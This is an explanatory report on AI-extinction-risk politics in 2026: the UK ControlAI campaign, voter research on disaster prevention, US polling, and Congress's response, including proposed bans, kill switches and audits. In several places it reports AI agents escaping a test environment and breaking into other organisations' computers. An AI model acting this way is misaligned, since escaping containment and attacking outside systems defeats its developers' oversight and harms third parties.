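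ControlAI's result is still impressive for a team of about three people working on a subject that few MPs had heard of. The People's Pledge, by contrast, had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and 61% of the public on its side before it started. But the comparison covers only well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so it can't show how unusual ControlAI's progress is among small groups that cold-email Parliament.

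Emails from constituents seem to have been much less effective than meetings. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to 5 to 10 signatures, according to the assessment. Each signature therefore took at least 1,000 emails, compared with about two meetings. But emails take volunteers little effort, and they may have made some parliamentarians more willing to accept a meeting.

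ControlAI could measure its own effect fairly easily. When more parliamentarians agree to a briefing than its staff can see in a month, it could randomly choose whom to brief first, then compare the two groups' signatures, questions and speeches before briefing the second group. It could also randomize whether parliamentarians see the list of famous names or hear the argument first. Staff could ask a few questions afterwards to find out whether those who signed can explain why AI might escape control.

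### From signatures to law

The campaign has produced activity in Parliament as well as signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. By September, the government had rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

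The one thing every signatory had asked for was binding rules for frontier models, but the government did not introduce them. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the subject. Mondaq noted that the comprehensive law promised under Keir Starmer had not appeared and had made no progress under his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham.

Sobel introduced his own bill the next day. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or get round the human authorities. Applying this definition does not require an estimate of the probability of extinction, but someone has to judge what a system could do, preferably before a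 company finishes building it. The bill tries to deal with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Although 93 people in Westminster had signed ControlAI's original statement by May, that statement called for regulation, a much smaller request than a ban, so 70 names is still notable. But Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills seldom become law. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November 2026, and according to Mondaq it was unlikely to get much further without government support.

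The briefings may have persuaded the people who heard them, even though no law followed. ControlAI mostly briefed backbenchers, while ministers decide which bills get the government's backing and most of Parliament's time. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza, who compiled these figures, acknowledges that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. Ministers may also have understood the warnings and decided that a national ban would cost Britain investment without stopping anyone abroad.

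Events outside Parliament make it harder still to judge what the briefings achieved. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, in *Time*, reported growing pressure for bans on both sides of the Atlantic. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti wrote that an Anthropic engineer's resignation and public warning had alerted lawmakers around the world to the threat. The briefings may have prepared some lawmakers to take the news seriously, or the news may have persuaded lawmakers who had not been briefed. Comparing how briefed and unbriefed MPs responded that month would help, but the briefed MPs had already shown interest by agreeing to a meeting, so any difference might not be due to the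 briefings.

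## Whether voters reward action on a catastrophe that has not happened

The British government also avoided a problem at the next election by turning down a ban on superintelligence. Within a few years, voters would have noticed effects of a ban such as lost investment and slower access to new products. If the ban had worked, there would have been no catastrophe, but voters would have seen the same result if the danger had never been real.

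Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next 50 years and that a law would halve that chance. The law would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 95% to 97.5%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, voters would have almost no evidence of whether the law had helped, and politicians need that evidence by the next election. Floods, fires and storms are common enough for researchers to check whether voters reward politicians who prepare for them.

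### What presidents gained from disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares US federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, firefighter training and earthquake planning. Healy and Malhotra matched spending in almost every US county with the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its permanent political leaning could not distort the results, and removed national swings.

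Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Most federal spending also went to relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million for preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

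That ratio looks wasteful given the estimated return on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra counted the three years before each presidential election as one cycle. When preparedness spending over two cycles was 1% higher, disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this reduction was worth about $49 million, while 1% of the preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7 of damage in one cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, and Healy and Malhotra estimate the total at about $15 per dollar spent, assuming that defences wear out by 6% a year and money could otherwise earn 4%.

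The $7 figure is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard the true value could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next one might achieve less if governments have already built the most useful defences. But the damage figures cover only property and crops, so any lives saved would be a further benefit.

Healy and Malhotra considered several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness.

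| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters prefer money paid to them personally | Separate direct payments from shared relief, such as clearing debris | Only direct payments won votes |
| Projects outlast the president who starts them | Count only projects finished within one term | Still no reward |
| Voters remember only recent spending | Count only the year before the election | Similar to the three-year results |
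| Voters notice only big projects | Look for a stronger response to larger sums | None found |
| The news covers relief more | No data on news coverage | Unknown |

The first result is discouraging for supporters of AI safety laws, which would protect everyone at once and pay nobody. But only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would have rewarded more such payments. Preparedness spending was also so small that many voters may not have known about it. Excluding a firefighting programme that expanded after the attacks of September 2001, it never reached $2 per person in the three years before an election.

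A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. The year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with 64% in favour. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top rebuilding concern. The 2008 question allowed only one answer, which exaggerates the fall, but the drop is so large that interest probably did decline somewhat.

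Governments may be able to make prevention more visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in prevention. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain that. President Bush's administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

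### Why a rational voter might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even fully rational voters could fail to reward prevention, a failure Healy and Malhotra attributed to short-sightedness. In the model, voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

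A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80 of every 100 politicians want to protect the public and 20 want to give contracts to their friends. All 20 of the corrupt politicians launch large flood-defence programmes, while only 8 of the honest ones do. A voter who sees a large programme should conclude there is a 71% chance (20 out of 28) that the politician behind it is corrupt. Voting that politician out is reasonable even for someone who wants better flood defences. Honest politicians who expect this reaction have reason to spend less, so large programmes continue to come mostly from corrupt politicians.

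If the main obstacle is suspicion about who benefits from prevention spending, teaching voters that prevention is good value won't help much, because they already believe it. They need a way to check who benefits, such as an independent audit. Voters could have the same suspicion about AI safety rules, since large companies might welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

### Voters who say they prefer prevention

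Healy and Malhotra studied what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they want. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly what they want, surveying 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

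The 2021 survey also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had either increased disaster spending or left it unchanged. To pay for any increase, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

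This result counts against Gailmard and Patty's explanation but doesn't refute it. People in the survey knew the money had gone to prevention, whereas voters in the model have to wonder about the politician's motives. Gilens and colleagues asked separately about corruption, and people rated it a weaker reason to prefer relief than several others.

Some respondents seem to have agreed with whatever position they were shown. After reading arguments for each kind of spending, respondents rated their support for putting prevention first and, separately, for putting relief first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who considered prevention before relief, support averaged 0.80 for prevention and 0.55 for relief. The two priorities contradict each other, so averages that add up to 1.35 suggest that some respondents supported both. Support for prevention was clearly higher, but it may have been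 less firm than the survey suggests.

Referendum results are somewhat reassuring. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all general-election referendums from legislatures in that period. With only 11 cases, that is a difference of about one referendum, so prevention was probably about as popular as other proposals. Referendums also present voters with the exact proposal, so they don't need to know who paid for a levee, as they would to reward a president for it.

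Lack of information could therefore reconcile the two sets of results, because voters may like prevention but not know which politicians provided it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in which Bechtel and Mannino concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information or are misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. According to Gilens and colleagues, the typical participant in that study still gave preparedness 48% of an imaginary $100 million budget.

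Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. That advice is riskier for AI. Floods are familiar, so the hypothetical governor did not have to persuade anyone that they happen. People also knew almost nothing about the governor except this spending, whereas voters in a real election would consider other issues, such as petrol prices.

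### What Americans believed about AI in 2026

By autumn 2026, most Americans already thought AI might endanger humanity. In a poll that Reuters published on 7 October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had reported that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico, and Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports an earlier poll.

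| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, via Blaze Media | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
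| Fox News | 28 February–2 March | 1,004 registered voters | Extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% |

These figures don't show that opinion changed during the year, because the questions set different standards. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say that AI "could" endanger humanity. In the Politico poll, 17% said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, yet the median American in both of Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of human extinction from any cause within a century at 5%.

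The Reuters/Ipsos figure was about the same as in August 2025, despite a year of public warnings and incidents in which AI agents broke into company networks. Those events may have changed few minds, or people may have come to think the outcome much more likely without this affecting the figure, because the question asked only whether it "could" happen. A voter whose estimate rose from 2% to 20% would probably have answered yes both times.

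Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Carlsmith's argument is about autonomous agents, so much of the 73% may reflect worries about a different route to catastrophe. Because 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, an AI company's support for a safety law could make some voters more suspicious of the law, as in Gailmard and Patty's model.

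### Liberals and conservatives move apart

National concern about AI can stay stable while it rises in some groups and falls in others. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two most worried answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) tracks answers to a broader question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

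| Question | Group | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| | Conservatives | 45% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | Democrats | 46% | 56% |
| | Republicans | 59% | 49% |

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points. Pew's June 2026 survey was the first in which Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed.

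One explanation is that people followed their party's leaders, since President Trump strongly supported AI development and opposed limits on it. Another is that some people changed their political label instead of their view of AI. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would need to survey the same people repeatedly rather than question new people each time.

Other polls show a smaller or opposite divide. In the Fox News poll, Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%) were more worried than average about AI taking control of humans. That poll came months before the summer's incidents, and losing control may worry conservatives more than other descriptions of the danger. In the Politico poll, 17% of voters on each side of the 2024 presidential election thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the shares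 were 72% on the left and 61% on the right. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious".

This divide affects how many votes a candidate could win by promising to prevent an AI catastrophe. If the most worried voters are liberals who already vote for Democrats, a Democratic candidate might use the issue to win a primary but gain few new votes in the general election. A Republican candidate might attract some worried moderates but annoy conservatives who want faster AI development.

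### When an advocacy group writes the question

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports much wider agreement on policy. The institute is an advocacy group, and it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It asked them to choose between pairs of policies:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.
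- A temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The wording of the options probably helped produce these margins. Mandatory standards were described as stopping AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users. A voter who thought that standards would fail, or that existing laws were enough, had no suitable answer.

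In one of the institute's own results, support for banning a local data centre depended on the alternative. Support was 57% when the alternative was letting the data centre operate without AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

Independent polls still support the institute's general finding. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The polls give less support to the institute's claim that partisan differences are negligible. The institute found gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions, but in the Reuters/Ipsos poll 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The institute also asked about an "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which almost anyone can support, while "stricter government regulation" raises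 older disagreements about the size of government.

None of these questions measured salience, because none made people weigh AI against other issues.

### What the 2026 exit poll measured

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 gave some evidence of how much data centres mattered to voters. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that more than half of voters considered "AI data centers" a major factor, but says that they were not the most crucial issue.

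Voters had more pressing concerns, and Nazzaro and Frazin list the main ones as the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) reports that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial to their vote, while 23% of all voters said the same about data centres. Voters could name several issues as crucial or major, so 56% is not the share who put AI first.

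The 56% also doesn't measure how many people voted because of extinction risk. The question combined AI with data centres, so someone who fears human extinction, someone who fears losing her job and someone whose electricity bill has doubled could all give the same answer. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices. He also mentioned the power of technology companies, but not extinction.

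The figure doesn't even set an upper limit on how many people vote to prevent extinction. If voters understood the question to be about data centres, someone who voted to prevent extinction but did not mind a local data centre might have called the issue unimportant. TPM's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, a commentary on the Politico poll, treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two separate sources of hostility to AI. The two overlap, since CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to oppose a data centre in their community.

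Blocking data centres also avoids much of the incentive problem that makes catastrophe prevention unrewarding for politicians. Voters can see and hear data centres, and a politician who blocks one can show voters the rejected permit. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promoted his state as a centre of AI development but later said it would stop issuing new data centre permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who criticised the move as a pause in name only and promised a full moratorium. The issue may have hurt him, but Republicans lost ground across the country because of the economy and the president's unpopularity.

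Many opponents of data centres did not change how they voted. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents backed Democrats, but some of them would have done so anyway. Exit-poll respondents may also name an issue as a reason for a choice they made on other grounds.

An experiment like the one with the imaginary governor could measure the effect of extinction risk on voters more directly. Researchers could describe a member of Congress who voted for mandatory AI safety tests at a stated cost, and randomly vary whether the purpose was to prevent extinction, protect jobs or keep electricity bills down. They would also vary the member's positions on inflation and health care, so that participants had to weigh AI against those issues. The results would show how much support each reason for the tests adds, and whether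 it is enough to outweigh a disagreement about the cost of living.

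## How the US Congress responded to extinction warnings in 2026

In September 2026, eight weeks before the congressional elections, two AI researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. By early December, Congress had not passed a law, and the members were still arguing over who should write one and what it should cover.

### Before the September warnings

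Some members had raised the danger months earlier. In March, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centres. Its first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI.

In April, a House subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable. AP reported that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He still wanted the government to fund safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

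Members other than Crane asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible rules in place, and imagined looking back in ten years when "the house is on fire".

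Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations' systems, and one of Meta's models hacked another company. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and his office cited these incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

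In July, six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. That month, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said a bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would address "catastrophic risks".

### The warning of 8 September

Jacob Coxon had worked on AI for three years, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced that he had resigned, giving up his shares in Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, agreed and estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

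Coxon described what other people believe, gave no probability and set a deadline of about 2030. Hubinger gave his own estimate of 10% over the decade to 2036, or about 1% a year if the danger were spread evenly. Neither explained the steps that would lead to extinction, so a member of Congress who read only these posts could have accepted or rejected the conclusion but not examined the premises.

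Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Well-known figures had given similar estimates for years, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Axios suggested that researchers sometimes use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that outsiders heard a safety warning, because almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing.

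Congress responded quickly. On 9 September, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Sanders invited senators to a private briefing. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel on a single subject. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow development. Two days later Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for every senator.

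### The reasons lawmakers gave

In the reports by Reuters, Axios, the Wall Street Journal and AFP, no member of Congress repeated Hubinger's 10% figure. Members gave other reasons for their positions.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems had broken into outside computers | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
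| AI systems had broken into outside computers | Ten House members from both parties | Faster progress on existing bills |
| Scientists and other experts had warned of mass deaths | Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat | A ban on superintelligence |
| China is also developing AI | Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator | Talks with China on safety and testing |
| China is also developing AI | Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House | No emergency session and no moratorium |
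| Voters think Congress has done nothing | John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator | A select committee |

Legislators can act on an incident more easily than on a probability. The disaster management subcommittee that Hawley chairs, for example, can demand documents about a hack. The sceptical forecasters in the eight-week debate also said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than a long chain of reasoning. But the incidents support only part of Carlsmith's fourth step, in which AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. They show that systems can act against their developers' wishes, but they caused far less damage than that, and they provide little evidence about whether people could recover from a much worse failure.

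The number may still have mattered in private, or reporters may have left it out of their quotations. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, quotes him saying that politicians were weighing a best case of huge disruption against a worst case of "an existential risk to humanity". If Silverman is right, Coxon's occupation mattered more than his argument. But Silverman was describing other people's thoughts, and campaigners had already briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices.

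One Democrat supported action without believing the warning. The senior Democrat on a House committee said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The same member favoured a select committee because it would save other committees' staff from having to study AI.

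### China, self-policing and suspicion of motives

President Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI causing extinction, but that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race. Johnson said the industry's fears were overstated and that companies could slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

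The argument about China is partly about the remedy, so someone can accept it and still think the risk is serious. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, split equally between American and Chinese systems. A ban that stopped only American developers would cut the risk to 5% at best, and the reduction would be smaller if Chinese companies sped up or American researchers moved abroad. Some people also fear what a government could do to its rivals with superintelligence, and they would see losing the race as a danger in itself.

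The argument about competition with China is strongest against a long pause that binds only one country. It is weaker against audits or incident reports, which need not delay a model by much, and Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a pretty good period". Supporters of a ban could also point to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. It is uncertain whether China would agree, and the bill would not delay an American ban until it did.

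Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He had some evidence for this, since in June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But such powers protect the public only if officials use them, and Trump had called the warnings a "hoax".

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office raised a similar objection to Johnson's faith in self-regulation. It pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That charge was too sweeping, because OpenAI had said it was slowing parts of its development. But the companies were still deciding for themselves when their promises applied.

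Other critics questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups that fund liberal causes and have ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policies, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Axios also reported suspicion that Anthropic was using fear as marketing shortly before selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

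Coxon said that the decision to leave was his own, and he had given up shares that might soon have been worth a great deal. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so the suspicion that the warnings were marketing is more plausible in his case. But he had also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract investors. A hidden motive would justify looking for independent evidence, but it would not make the warning false.

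Republicans reacted in different ways. Cruz called the subject "scary stuff" on television and worked on the Thune-Klobuchar bill while questioning Coxon's motives. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to design its own rules and Congress to then write some of them into law.

### The Senate talks and the White House accord

The Thune-Klobuchar bill seemed to have the best chance, because the majority leader, a committee chairman and a Democrat backed it. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. By 16 September, the chance to act before the elections had almost gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,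 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so his committee could not take it up until after the election.

The House met for only four days between the warning and the election. Johnson used some of that time for a bill on data centres and gave no sign of planning a wider AI law.

Also on 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an agreement at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It resembles what Johnson had asked for but adds an outside check he had not mentioned. The signing can't have caused the stall, because Everett and Gold had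 reported the stall before dawn that day. Senators may have known the White House was preparing something, though.

### How the bills define the danger

Turning a warning into law requires deciding what the government must prove before it can act. Proposals that drew on the same fears set very different requirements.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban any AI system that exceeds human abilities in most fields or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Under either test, the government would have to show what a system can do, but not what it is likely to do. It would therefore have to prove in each case Carlsmith's first step, that such systems are possible, and the ability to take power that his fifth step requires. It would not have to show that the system seeks power, that its developers can't make it safe or that people would fail to stop it, because Congress would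 have settled those steps for every such system by passing the law.

This approach lets the government act before any damage occurs, but it creates a measurement problem. Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. Comparing a system with people is easier, but the result doesn't show whether the system is dangerous. The wording has already changed once. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which might have included some existing models. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* gives the narrower version of 23 September, which covers systems that exceed people in most fields. Precise wording matters because a person who breaks the ban could spend up to 20 years in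 prison.

The same bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules. The pause would require no proof of danger. According to The Standard, it would generally apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department could adjust each year.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove much more before it could block a model. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms. A model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that causes over $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours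 to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could make that request.

The damage threshold is a thousandth of the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth step, and nobody would have to prove that humanity would lose power or die out. It would be harder to prove that one particular model poses the danger now. Hubinger's estimate would not be enough because it covers the whole industry over ten years. The reported terms set a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A model with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, but a judge would still have to decide whether a 1% chance makes the harm foreseeable and imminent.

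A model could also contribute to a catastrophe without meeting this test, for example by helping to design a more dangerous successor. Casar said his bill was aimed at this kind of self-improvement. However, Anthropic's high bar applies only to blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents whether or not anyone had found an imminent risk. Requiring a judge's approval would also make it harder for a government to shut down a company for political reasons, and Anthropic may have had its June suspension in mind.

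Anthropic has a conflict of interest in drafting rules for itself. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called its draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The House bill would make large developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, so it does not fit well with the common suspicion that large AI companies want rules that crush small rivals.

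Three other federal proposals avoid asking the government to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

- **Hawley and Blumenthal's bill** would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to federal tests before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would probe the likelihood of several dangers, including loss of control and scheming. Carlsmith's third and fourth steps would become questions for research.
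- **The "kill switch" bill**, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It aims at the fifth step, when people try to regain control. A system capable of defeating the switch would defeat the law too.
- **The Senate negotiators** considered a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, which would move the burden of proof from the government to the developer.

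State laws already require some disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses and report safety incidents within 15 days, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explained before the bill passed. To fine a company, the state has to show that the company failed to meet these duties, which is much easier than showing that its model might kill people. Anthropic's draft takes its $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from Californian law, where they define the risks that developers must assess and report, but uses them to limit when a judge may block a model. On 9 September, California became the first state to set rules for independent auditors of AI products.

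California, Illinois and New York have passed their own AI safeguards. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that most Democrats oppose weakening these laws, while technology groups complain about the cost of following rules that differ from state to state. Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would override state laws on AI development for three years. A senator could therefore support every safety measure in one of these bills and still vote against it to protect the laws of Illinois or California.

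### Plans for the next Congress

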